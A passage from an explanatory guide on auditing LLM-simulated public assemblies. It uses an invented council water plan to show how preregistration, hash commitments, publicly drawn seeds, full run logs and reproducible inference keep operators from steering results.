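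The winning configuration was OpenAI's o4-mini with little reasoning. In the calibration half, it produced a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 for humans, an error of 0.003 before rounding. In the confirmation half, it produced -0.02, compared with 0.357 for humans. That error, 0.381, is larger than the typical error of an untuned configuration.

This is overfitting, which means choosing something because it fits chance features of the data at hand. The first match meant little. If 232 values were spread evenly between -0.40 and 0.78, they would lie about 0.005 apart, so one of them would almost certainly land within 0.003 of the human figure. The human figure was also mostly noise, since it more than doubled from one half to the other. An operator that published only the calibration result would have appeared to have an excellent simulator.

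The same test went much better in the second study, which had 250 people in each half. The best configuration scored 0.877 in calibration and 0.804 in confirmation. Cummins thinks the larger sample probably explains the difference, though he doesn't rule out other causes. An operator should at least check that the human figure is stable before tuning anything to match it.

The confirmation half can be used only once. If the chosen configuration fails and the operator tries the next-best ones on the same people, the operator is using the confirmation half for calibration.

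### What to write down in advance

Lin (2025) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that preregistration is essential for research on language models because the data are so easy and cheap to generate. The table shows what an operator could register for the invented water assembly.

| Item | Entry for the invented water assembly |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, answer options and full briefing |
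| Use | Background for councillors before a public hearing, which still takes place |
| Success criterion | Simulated support within 5 points of a reference panel's on at least six of eight other questions about local charges; otherwise the council receives no figure |
| Profiles | The file of 100 profiles and the rule for drawing them from the census |
| Prompts | Every word the model receives, plus speaking order and number of rounds |
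| Model | A dated version, its settings, and a substitute if the provider withdraws it |
| Number of runs | 100, all reported, with the average as the headline figure |
| Counting rule | Yes votes divided by all 100 seats, so abstentions don't help the plan |
| Exclusion rule | One retry for an unreadable vote, which then counts as an abstention; no run dropped for any reason |

The operator must choose a specific measurement as its success criterion before running the simulation. In Cummins's first study, configurations that did well on one measure often did badly on another, and those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the link between the questionnaires. An operator that chooses its measure afterwards can usually find one that makes its favourite configuration look good.

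Researchers should also justify the number of runs. A single run of the invented assembly varies by about five votes, but the average of 100 runs would vary by about half a vote, which is precise enough to tell 48% from a majority. Lin also allows researchers to keep running the simulation until the margin of error shrinks to a width chosen beforehand. This stopping rule is harmless because it doesn't depend on which side is ahead, whereas stopping when the plan first reaches 51% would steer the result.

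Exclusions, like abstentions, can decide a close vote. If the invented assembly splits 48 to 52 and the operator drops five no votes that the software failed to read, the plan has 48 votes out of 95, or 50.5%. In Cummins's second study, the number of people with complete simulated answers ranged from 0 to all 500, depending on the configuration.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, followed most of this procedure for a survey of Baltimore residents. They simulated 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted the answers to 22 questions introduced in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the model, prompt, predictions, tests and pass marks in July 2026, before any resident had received the 2026 survey.

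After 1,161 residents had replied, four of the six main predictions passed. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. It barely predicted how the gap between conservatives and liberals would vary from question to question (0.08). Researchers who chose their tests after seeing the replies could have quietly left that result out.

The same study shows why an operator should register the exclusion rule and save the raw answers. The researchers found that their code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. Correcting this raised the correlation for differences between full-time workers and unemployed people from 0.43, which failed, to 0.57, which passed. They published both figures and explained the error, so readers can see that one of the four successes depends on a later correction, although that correction used no answers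 from the new survey. Lin recommends doing the same for every departure from a registered plan, giving the reason and reporting the original analysis beside the revised one.

Few people write a working prompt at the first attempt, so Lin proposes registering the design in two stages. For the water assembly, the operator would first register the configurations it plans to compare, the human data and the success criterion. It would then calibrate on half the panel and half the questions about other local charges, register the winning configuration as its final design, and confirm it on the people and questions it had held back. It would run simulations about the water plan only after that confirmation. The operator would hold back questions as well as people because it needs a configuration that works on a question it has not tuned for.

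### Sealing the design with a hash

The simplest way to fix a design is to publish all of it on an independent registry that records the date. If the operator has a good reason to wait, such as needing to edit profiles that describe real people, it can publish a commitment in the meantime, which is a fingerprint of the file that reveals nothing about its contents.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same string, but changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

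To make the commitment, the operator gathers the whole design in a file $d$, generates a long random string $r$, and computes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, d)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the operator joins the two together. It publishes $c$ before the runs and releases $d$ and $r$ afterwards, and anyone can then repeat the computation and compare. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if outsiders knew everything in the file except whether the temperature was 0.7 or 1, they could hash both versions and see which one matched.

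Someone other than the operator has to supply the date, since an operator can backdate a page on its own website. A public registry or a newspaper notice would do. The timestamp then proves that the file existed by that day and that the operator hasn't changed it since.

A hash commitment proves much less than people may assume. An operator could commit to forty designs and later reveal only the one that gave the answer it wanted, so the registry should list every commitment made for a question, and the council should reject a result if any of them stays sealed. If the model runs on a company's servers, the operator has no copy of the weights to hash and can only commit to a version name. Lin warns that providers sometimes change models without notice, so even the name may not identify the exact model. A valid hash also doesn't show that the briefing was fair.

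### Trial runs that nobody sees

The most serious gap is that a commitment doesn't show what the operator did before making it. Preregistration is powerful in studies of people because the data usually don't exist yet. The operator of a simulation can generate the data privately in an afternoon, find a design whose results it likes, and register that one. It can then follow every rule, so that the hash matches and every registered run appears in the report.

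Suppose that support across reasonable designs for the invented water assembly is normally distributed, with a mean of 48% and a standard deviation of 5 points. By a rough calculation, an operator that privately tries five designs, running each often enough to average out the luck, can expect the best to give about 54%. With twenty designs, it can expect about 57%. Repeating the simulation with fresh seeds doesn't protect against this, because a favourable prompt raises support in every run, whereas the advantage of a lucky seed disappears in new runs and the average falls back to 48%.

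Bafna and colleagues had a partial defence that the water assembly lacks. They were predicting answers that no resident had yet given, so they could not have learned from private trials which version would turn out to be right. An operator that wants the water plan to pass can choose a version by looking at the simulated votes, without knowing what residents think. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such choices are easy to exploit and hard to detect because the experiments are cheap to repeat and lack reporting norms.

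The easiest counter-measure is to require a signed declaration listing every pilot run. Lin asks researchers to disclose even the prompts they tried and abandoned, and Bafna and colleagues reported that they chose GPT-4.1 after it beat six other models on the 2024 survey. A dishonest operator can still lie in its declaration, but a former employee or an invoice could then expose a specific false statement. If no declaration is required, an operator breaks no rule by leaving pilots out of its report.

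Logged computing access is harder to evade. The operator would have to run everything through one account, and the company hosting the model would send the full log to an independent body. The log would include trial runs on that account, but not runs on a second account under another name or runs of a downloadable model on a private machine. Logging is therefore most useful for models available from a single provider, though the operator could still rehearse on a similar model elsewhere.

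Another option is to have the prompts written by people who have no access to the model and no stake in the water plan. Without access, they can't test the prompts and adjust them to get a particular result. Untested prompts tend to break, though, so the operator could try them on an unrelated question, such as library opening hours, and tell the writers only about technical faults like unreadable votes. Because chatbots are so widely available, the writers' lack of access has to be taken partly on trust, and it may matter more that they have no stake in the outcome.

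Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to remove the opportunity for p-hacking. The researcher refines the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the real analysis on the first of those to be released. Normally, only the developer could have tested the procedure on that model beforehand. The protection is incomplete if successive models have similar biases, because a prompt tuned to produce a desired result on the old model may still produce it on the new one.

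Using the new model also creates a practical problem for a simulated public, because the model has no record of matching real people. The operator would first have to put it through the confirmation test, with every prompt already frozen. If it failed, the operator would have to wait for another eligible model before getting a result.

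## Draw the random seeds in public and report every run

Results can vary between runs even after the design is frozen. Two runs of the invented water assembly with the same model and prompts can end at 44 and 53 yes votes, so an operator who can choose which run to report still has control over the result.

### Where chance enters

Besides sampling words at random, the computer draws random numbers to decide which profiles get the 100 seats, who shares a room if the assembly splits into small groups, who speaks first and which answer comes first on the ballot. Jang and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated citizen the two positions in a random order.

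Chance can even affect what a profile contains. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), language models choose which survey variables belong in a profile, and their choices vary. The researchers therefore repeated the selection up to 100 times for each question and model, shuffling the list of variables between attempts. In one version of the method, they kept the five variables chosen most often. An operator that ran the selection a few times and kept its favourite result would be steering the deliberation before it began.

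### Steering without a false statement

Suppose the operator of the invented water assembly runs the simulation with 20 random seeds and reports only the best run. Every sentence in the report can be true even though it leaves out the other 19 runs.

If the 100 citizens vote independently, each with a 48% chance of a yes, the standard deviation of the yes total is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.48 \times 0.52}$, or about 5 votes. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 runs averages about 57%. A single run has about an 8.1% chance of reaching 55%, which makes the chance that at least one of 20 does so

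$$1 - (1 - 0.081)^{20} \approx 0.81$$

This normal approximation is slightly low, and counting in whole votes gives about 87%. An operator that only wants a majority will seldom need 20 attempts. About three runs in ten produce a majority, so the operator would need just over three attempts on average.

A common score for code-writing models, pass@k, counts a success if any of $k$ programs passes the tests. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, accept this for software, where one working program is enough. But finding majority support in one of 20 simulation runs is not a comparable success.

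Averaging many runs removes most of the operator's advantage. The table shows what happens in the invented assembly if the operator makes 20 attempts and reports the highest figure.

| What counts as one attempt | Standard deviation, in points | Average of the best of 20 attempts | Runs the operator must pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5.0 | 57.3% | 20 |
| Average of 10 runs | 1.6 | 51.0% | 200 |
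| Average of 50 runs | 0.7 | 49.3% | 1,000 |
| Average of 100 runs | 0.5 | 48.9% | 2,000 |

With averages of 50 runs, the operator gains only about 1.3 points from its thousand runs and has about a 5% chance of finding an average above 50%.

### Why someone has to measure the spread

These figures treat the votes like 100 separate coin tosses. Citizens who influence one another don't vote independently. If each has the same chance $p$ of voting yes, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two citizens' votes from one run to the next, the standard deviation of the yes total among $n$ citizens is

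$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

A correlation of only 0.05 between citizens' votes raises the standard deviation from 5 votes to about 12 in the invented assembly, because the correlation applies to all 4,950 pairs of citizens. The best of 20 runs would then average about 71%. Votes could be correlated in this way if citizens tended to back whichever side took an early lead.

The spread can also be much smaller than 5 votes. If 48 of the profiles always produce a yes and the other 52 always produce a no, every run ends at 48. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports something close to this for a model that made a forecast three times from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation lay between the responses rather than between repeated calls. If the invented assembly's votes were as stable as those forecasts, its total would vary by about one vote between runs with the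 same 100 profiles. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who found almost no variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several nuanced social-science questions.

In a simulation that stable, trying several seeds and keeping the most favorable result would gain very little, so drawing seeds in public may not be worth the trouble. But if the seed also selects the profiles, a new seed brings in people with different leanings, and much of the variation returns. A narrow spread also doesn't show that the results are accurate, since the model may be making the same mistake in every run.

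The debates that Jang and colleagues ran show how much the spread of results can depend on the question. Each debate began with three simulated citizens on each side, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. On whether to adapt to climate change first or switch to clean energy first, an average of 5.95 of the six citizens ended up favouring adaptation, which leaves almost no room for results to vary by chance. On a choice between tougher environmental penalties and voluntary efforts, an average of 2.5 of the six favoured penalties, so different runs could end quite differently.

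The same researchers measured how much discussion changed each room. They ran the version without discussion twice and subtracted the variation between those runs. They found that hearing the other speakers changed the final count by about a third of a citizen per room with their main model. Without the second run, they would have attributed some random variation to the discussion.

Cui and Alexander measured variation within single configurations much more systematically, though on a different task. They had six models write code to analyse government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, and ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompting method and temperature ten times. Identical settings gave different numbers, even at temperature 0, and the estimated relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others. In most runs it was not statistically significant, but a few would have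 led a reader to conclude that it was.

The models in that experiment were analysing data, not playing citizens, so the size of the variation probably doesn't apply to simulated debates. Its shape may be more relevant, because the estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models chose among a few ways of analysing the data, such as how to handle missing records. Debate results could cluster too, for example if the water plan did well whenever somebody mentioned drought in the first round. If half the runs ended near 40 and half near 56, the average would be 48, even though no run ended near it. So the operator should publish the whole distribution, as Cui and Alexander recommend for data analysis.

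Multiple answers from one run should not be counted as separate runs. *Beyond Averages* (2026) simulated 52 shoppers facing 12 promotions, five times each. In the versions that included reasoning, the researchers generated one piece of reasoning per shopper in each run and put it into the prompts for all 12 promotions. This keeps a shopper consistent, but a single odd piece of reasoning can affect 12 answers. Treating a shopper's 60 answers as 60 independent draws would therefore underestimate the uncertainty. The same applies to a water assembly that holds one debate and then polls its citizens on 12 tariffs.

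### Commit, draw, run, publish

Four steps in a fixed order take the choice of runs away from the operator.

1. The operator commits to the design, including the number of runs and the rule for failed ones.
2. A source outside the operator's control produces a random number, at a time and by a method that the design names.
3. The operator runs the simulation the declared number of times, with seeds derived from that number.
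4. The operator publishes every run, including crashes and refusals.

If the operator learns the seed before committing to the design, the rest of the procedure is useless. Even with a fixed seed, changing "residents" to "households" in the prompt changes what the simulated citizens say, which amounts to a new draw. An operator that knew the seed could try 20 harmless wordings in private, commit to the one that happened to give 57%, and follow every later step honestly. The result would come from chance rather than slanted wording, so critics who read the prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

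One public number is enough for all the runs. If $S$ is the public number, the operator can set the seed for run $i$ to

$$s_i = H(S \,\|\, i)$$

where $H$ is a hash function like the one that seals the design. Anyone can recompute all 100 seeds, and the operator can't replace run 17 with a luckier one. Adding a label for each question would let one drawing cover a large batch, which is the only practical way to seed something like Leike's millions of value judgments.

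Public seeds control only the randomness that the operator can set. If a hosted model doesn't accept a seed, the public seed can still determine the profiles, rooms and speaking order, but the operator could repeat a run until it liked the speeches. The main protections are then a large number of runs and a log from the hosting company.

### Dice, beacons and rival parties

Colorado follows the same order when it audits elections. According to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*, the secretary of state chooses the contests to audit by the Friday after election day. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's rules, counties that compare individual ballots then have until 5 p.m. on the tenth day after the election to upload their ballot inventory and the scanners' reading of each ballot, along with a hash of each file. Three days later, people at a public meeting roll ten-sided dice to produce a seed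 of at least 20 digits, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025). A county can no longer change its records without detection by the time it can work out which ballots the auditors will examine.

*Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 General Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2024) reports that the dice rolls produced the number 53417960661093690826. Staff entered it into open-source software to generate a list of ballots. Because the number and the software are public, others can reproduce the list, which no one could have predicted before the dice were rolled.

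States differ in who rolls the dice. In Georgia, twenty participants each rolled one die at a public event (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, ten state employees took turns on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Texas also livestreamed the dice for its first statewide audit of this kind (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). Someone watching a livestream can see the numbers but can't check whether the dice are loaded. If the invented council expects a fight over its water plan, it should have opponents bring some of the dice.

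Dice are easy to understand, but people have to meet to watch them being rolled. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule, so it suits an operator that runs simulations every day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built one that issues a signed 512-bit number every minute. The operator has to name the exact minute in advance, since otherwise it could search a day's 1,440 numbers for one that gives the result it wants. Users also have to trust that nobody at the beacon leaks numbers before they are published. Some beacons reduce that risk by having several organisations compute each number jointly.

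Rival parties can also make the seed themselves. Supporters of the plan, opponents and a university each choose a long random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number after all the hashes are public. The operator then hashes the three numbers together to produce the seed. If even one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, nobody could have predicted the seed.

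The last party to reveal its number can compute the seed before anyone else, run the assembly, and claim to have lost the number if it dislikes the result. If the parties then start again, a supporter in that position gets two chances at a majority. For a single run of the invented assembly, that raises the probability of a majority from 31% to 52%. Each party should therefore leave a sealed copy of its number with a notary, who opens it if the party doesn't reveal the number.

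For a single contested question like the water plan, dice are probably the best choice. Residents can follow a dice roll without knowing what a hash is, and the council can hold one at an ordinary public meeting.

### What citizens' assemblies do with lottery balls

Organisers of real citizens' assemblies have a similar problem when they choose the members. They usually send out thousands of invitations, then use software to pick from the volunteers a panel that meets quotas for age, gender and other characteristics. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, point out that because the best software does this out of public view, observers can't confirm that a given volunteer had any chance of being picked. They wanted a method that lets people understand each volunteer's chances, and check that the draw follows them, without thinking hard about probability.

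In Flanigan and colleagues' method, the organisers prepare 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas, number them from 000 to 999 and publish an anonymised list. They then draw three digits from lottery machines to pick the panel. A volunteer who appears on 80 of the panels has an 8% chance of being selected, which anyone can check by counting. The organisers of a Michigan assembly used a lottery like this in 2020. When the researchers tested the method on 11 real pools of volunteers, they could choose the 1,000 panels so that each person's chance was almost exactly what the fairest software would have given.

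The list has to be constructed carefully. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) considers a simpler version in which software draws the listed panels at random. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, it is 99% certain that nobody's chance of being selected changes by more than 2.5 percentage points. This limit rises as the list gets shorter, to about 8 points for 1,000 panels, which is a large change for someone who started with a 10% chance.

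An operator could choose simulated citizens in the same way, with 1,000 numbered sets of 100 profiles. However, only the last step of such a lottery is public. This matters far more in a simulation because the operator can run every set privately before it publishes the list, while organisers of a real assembly can't find out how each possible panel would vote. Suppose average support in the invented water assembly varies between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points. An operator that prepared 2,000 sets and listed only the more favourable half would raise expected support from 48% to just over 50%, even though the lottery itself would be fair. To prevent this, the operator should commit to the rule for building the sets and build them from the public seed.

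The public seed is also useful after the runs. Councillors will want to read a debate, but few will read a hundred, so the operator has to show them an example. The operator could easily choose the run with the most eloquent supporters, and using the public seed to select the example prevents this.

### Accounting for every run

Declaring the number of runs in advance is only useful if the report includes all of them. The operator should publish a log with one line for each run number, giving the seed, the start and finish times, the yes votes, no votes and abstentions, and the reason for any failure. Jang and colleagues set a good example by releasing the output of every run along with their code. They also report that fewer than 0.4% of answers in each reactor run were unreadable.

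Crashes need a separate rule, because an operator that watches the votes come in can stop a run that is going badly and call it a crash. If the operator of the invented assembly lost the lowest 30 of its 100 runs this way, the average of the rest would rise from 48% to about 50.5%. Losing the lowest ten would add about one point. The safest rule is to repeat a crashed run with the same seed. If the seed reproduces the run, the operator gains nothing by stopping it. If it doesn't, the log should keep the partial transcript and the report should show how much the missing runs could have changed the average. For example, five missing runs that would each have ended ten votes below the average could change it by only half a vote.

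Retries should also have a limit. *Beyond Averages* allowed two retries for each failed call, and disclosed this limit, the number of runs, and that it had not fixed a seed. Without a limit, the operator could keep asking a simulated citizen who gives an awkward answer until it gets a better one, and describe the earlier answers as failures.

Refusals are harder to dismiss than crashes because they are rarely random. A model might refuse to speak as a citizen with offensive views, and leaving such citizens out changes who is in the assembly. Cummins argues that refusals and garbled answers are part of a configuration's performance. In his first study, an average of 99% of simulated people had complete answers, but in one configuration only 21% did. A reader who saw only the final figure from that configuration wouldn't know that it left out almost four in five people.

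### Signs of seed shopping

Some evidence of seed shopping is visible in the report. Seeds from a public drawing, or 1 to 100 in order, need no explanation, but a single run on seed 7316 suggests that the operator may have tried other seeds and left them out. This is weak evidence, because people pick unusual numbers for innocent reasons, and an operator can also keep an ordinary seed and try different wordings until one gives the desired result. Gaps in the run numbers are stronger evidence, as is a bill for 60 runs when the report contains 20.

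Auditors can also run the published design again with fresh seeds and see where the reported result falls. If the operator ran the simulation once and reported what it got, that run should look like any other. Out of $N$ fresh runs, let $k$ be the number with at least as many yes votes as the reported one. The probability that an honest single run would rank so high is then at most

$$\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

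Suppose the operator of the invented water assembly reports 57 yes votes. The auditors make 199 fresh runs, and 8 of them reach 57 or more. Counting the reported run as well, the probability is 9/200, or 4.5%. The fresh runs supply the actual distribution, so this calculation doesn't assume that citizens vote independently or that the results follow a bell curve.

A result of 4.5% justifies asking for the operator's logs, but it doesn't prove anything. A council that tested 100 honest operators would expect four or five results this extreme. But an operator that picked the best of 20 runs would report 57 or more about 60% of the time, roughly 13 times as often as an honest one.

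The test is much weaker against an operator that wants only a narrow win. If the operator had stopped at its first majority and reported 51 yes votes, about three in ten fresh runs would match or beat that figure, and the auditors would have no reason for suspicion. Seed shopping is easiest when the vote is close, which is also when a single reported run gives auditors the least evidence.

Reporting averages makes the check far more sensitive. Suppose the operator claims an average of 51% over 50 runs, and 50 fresh runs average 48%. If citizens vote independently, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about one point, and chance would produce a three-point gap in the operator's favour about once in 750 comparisons. The auditors would have good grounds to conclude that the operator had dropped some runs or used a different design from the published one. They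 can make the fresh runs only if they still have access to the same model and everything else needed to run it.

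## Publish enough for outsiders to repeat the simulation

Auditors who want to rerun the invented water assembly need everything that went into the original runs, as well as the original output to compare with their own. The table lists what the operator should release.

| Item | What to publish | What outsiders can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and their hash, or the provider's exact dated version | Whether the model named in the report wrote the debate |
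| Prompts | Every word the model receives, including the briefing and standing instructions | Whether a hidden line favoured one side |
| Profiles | All 100 profiles and the program that drew them | Whether the assembly resembles the city |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits and any cut-off for unlikely words | Whether a citizen who leans 52 to 48 against the plan could ever have voted for it |
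| Seeds | The public number and the rule that turns it into a seed for each run | Whether the operator kept drawing until it liked the votes |
| Inference software and hardware | Versions of the programs that run the model, the type of chip and the numerical precision | Whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from tampering |
| Transcripts | Every answer exactly as the model wrote it | Whether the counted votes are the votes in the debate |
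| Discarded runs | The output of pilots, crashes and abandoned runs, with reasons | Whether the reported runs are typical |
| Counting code | The program that turns raw answers into percentages | Whether the operator treated abstentions and unreadable votes as it had promised |

If operators publish a cleaned file of votes without the raw answers, outsiders cannot discover whether the code wrongly discarded valid answers, as it did for Bafna and colleagues. Sampling settings are also easy to leave out. The research agency Verian complains in *What is “Synthetic Sample”* that the effects of these settings on simulated survey samples are rarely documented.

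A complete package can still be hard to run on someone else's computer, as Miske and colleagues found with some of the social science code they tested. Before publishing the package, the operator should ask a stranger to run it, and should include a short test debate with its expected output so others can check their set-up.

### Why the same seed can give different text

An outsider who has every item in the table may still get different speeches. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, so adding 4 twice leaves the total at 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

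A language model adds up billions of numbers for every word. Differences of this kind are usually too small to matter, but they do matter when two words are almost equally likely or when a random draw falls almost exactly on the border between two words. The program then picks a different word, which becomes part of the prompt for everything that follows. In a debate, other simulated citizens then reply to the altered speech.

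When a simulation is repeated, a simulated citizen's speech can change depending on how many other people are using the model at that moment. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines trace this variation to the way servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. It divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. They argue that a common explanation, that a graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong, because repeating one large multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

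To measure how much a model's answers vary, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and collected answers of 1,000 tokens each. They set the temperature to 0, which should produce only one answer, but got 80 different ones. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common version appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. If each of the 100 citizens in the invented water assembly made three speeches of 100 tokens, the debate would be thirty times as long as one of these answers, and an ordinary server would hardly ever repeat it word for word.

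The solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines rewrote the software to do this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first rewritten version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. That delay is easily acceptable for an assembly that finishes in minutes. But a different chip or software version can change the numbers again, so the release list includes both.

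A dishonest operator could exploit the variation. Even if the seeds come from a public drawing, rerunning seed 17 on a busy server gives a new debate, so the operator can repeat the run until it likes the result and blame the server when nobody else can reproduce it. With the rewritten software on the declared hardware, rerunning seed 17 would produce the same debate.

### When a re-run counts as a match

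If the operator used such software, auditors can demand an identical re-run. They run the package on the same type of hardware, hash their transcript and compare the hash with the operator's. If even one character differs, the check fails and the operator has to explain why.

Otherwise the auditors can only ask whether their fresh runs give about the same results as the operator's. It isn't enough to look for a statistically significant difference and pass the operator if there is none, because an audit of three runs would hardly ever find one. The auditors should have to show that any difference is small. They could pass the operator if

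$$|\bar{x}-\bar{y}| + 1.645\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}} \le \delta$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the operator's average over $n$ runs, $\bar{y}$ is the auditors' average over $m$ runs, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\delta$ is the largest difference that both sides agreed beforehand to tolerate. The second term is an allowance for chance.

In the invented water assembly, the limit could be 2 points, because unsteered support for the plan is 48%, two points short of half. If citizens vote independently, $s$ is about 5. With 100 reported runs and 400 fresh ones, the allowance for chance is 0.92 points, so the two averages may differ by at most 1.08 points. An honest operator would pass about 95% of the time. An operator that secretly used a design that added 2 points to the plan's support would pass only 5% of the time. Making only 100 fresh runs would save the auditors money,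 but an honest operator would then fail almost one audit in four.

The auditors should also compare the spread of the totals, since two sets of totals can have the same average but very different spreads. Even a good match supports only the totals, because an operator could report them correctly and still rewrite the opponents' speeches in the one debate that councillors read.

### Showing that the model wrote the transcripts

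Auditors can check a transcript without generating a new one. They give the published model the published prompts and transcript, then compute the probability the model assigns to each token in the transcript. Because the model always works from the published text, a rounding difference at one token doesn't spread to the rest of the debate. This check is also faster than generating a new debate, since the processor can handle many tokens at once.

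At temperature 0, every token should be the model's most likely choice or nearly tied with it. At higher temperatures some unlikely words are normal, but a sentence that a person inserted, or a speech from another model, would tend to contain too many of them. A secret line in the prompt would also shift the probabilities, though auditors might need a long transcript to notice a subtle shift.

Votes are harder to check because either answer is plausible. In the invented water assembly, each citizen has a 48% probability of voting yes, so an operator could change five no votes to yes without producing an improbable word. Auditors can catch this only if they have the seeds. The seed fixes the random number behind each vote, and auditors can use that number and the probabilities to work out what the vote should have been. A vote would remain in doubt only if its random number fell almost exactly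 on the border between yes and no.

The auditors can check a random sample of the speeches. If the operator altered one speech in twenty, a sample of 59 would include an altered one about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in a ballot audit. The main difficulty is that the auditors need the weights and a computer large enough to run them. A model with 235 billion weights takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than a desktop computer's graphics card can hold.

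Hardware attestation can help when a company keeps its weights secret. Some data-centre processors can run a program in a protected area, hash the software and weights in it, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the company has published the hash of its model, and the protected program also signs each transcript, outsiders can confirm that those weights produced the transcript without seeing the weights. Outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer, and the company has to buy suitable chips and adapt its software. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine, which the company hosting the model always has. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a slant in the weights.

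A genuine transcript may also be the best of forty. An append-only public log makes the other 39 harder to hide. Each new entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Anyone who saved yesterday's last hash will notice if the operator later deletes or edits an older entry. Web browsers use public logs built on a similar principle to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The method takes almost no computing power, but several people have to save the hashes and compare them, because a dishonest operator could show one log to the council and another to reporters.

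The operator could also leave a run out of the log. To prevent this, the attested software could write each run number to the log before it releases any speeches. A run that the operator abandoned would then appear in the log without a result. Runs on a different machine would still be missing from the log.

### Open-weight or hosted models

These checks are much easier with an open-weight model. Outsiders can keep their own copy, compare its hash with the published one, recompute any transcript and run the assembly again ten years later. Providers of hosted models change versions and retire old ones, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the run and the transcripts are the only evidence left.

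Hosted models have two advantages over downloaded ones. The best are usually some months ahead of the best open-weight models, and the hosting company can keep a record of runs that the operator can't edit. An operator with a downloaded model can do as many private trial runs as it likes.

An open-weight model that is some months behind hosted ones may not be much worse at simulating a public. The most accurate configuration in Cummins's first study used GPT-3.5, even though the study also tested newer models. A model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily better at predicting what a retired bus driver thinks of water charges. The operator can check whether the lag matters by testing an open-weight model and a hosted one against the same reference panel.

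If a council may have to defend a result years later, the best arrangement is probably to run an open-weight model on a computer managed by someone other than the operator, such as a university. The university can keep the log while outsiders keep copies of the weights, although this doesn't prevent private rehearsals. If the operator has a good reason to use a hosted model, it should get the provider's written agreement to keep that version available until outsiders have made their runs and the time for appeals has passed.

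### Profiles that describe real people

The release list conflicts with privacy when simulated citizens stand in for real people. Bafna and colleagues used 258 survey answers per resident, and far fewer can single someone out. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations. If the answers were independent and evenly split, about nine in ten residents of a city of 100,000 would have a unique combination.

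Removing names is therefore not enough. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), revised in June 2026, requires members to consider what readily available AI tools could work out from the data they release. Similarly, the joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) requires researchers to make sure that nobody can trace a person's identity by combining datasets, even with AI.

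The speeches can also identify real people. A simulated citizen might begin with "as a midwife with four sons", and the full prompt contains her profile. Courtright's *Code in Action*, written for the Insights Association, an American trade body, advises researchers to check whether a model's output could identify the people behind the data. It also warns that people who answered a survey may not expect anyone to build simulated respondents from their answers.

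One solution is tiered access. The public would get the prompts with the profiles left out, the rule for choosing profiles, a comparison with the census, and every vote. Auditors, some chosen by the plan's opponents, would read the full profiles and transcripts on a secure computer and take away only totals and a list of faults. Each represented person could see their own profile. Before the runs, the operator would publish a separate cryptographic commitment to each profile, so that the auditors could confirm that the operator hadn't swapped any profiles afterwards.

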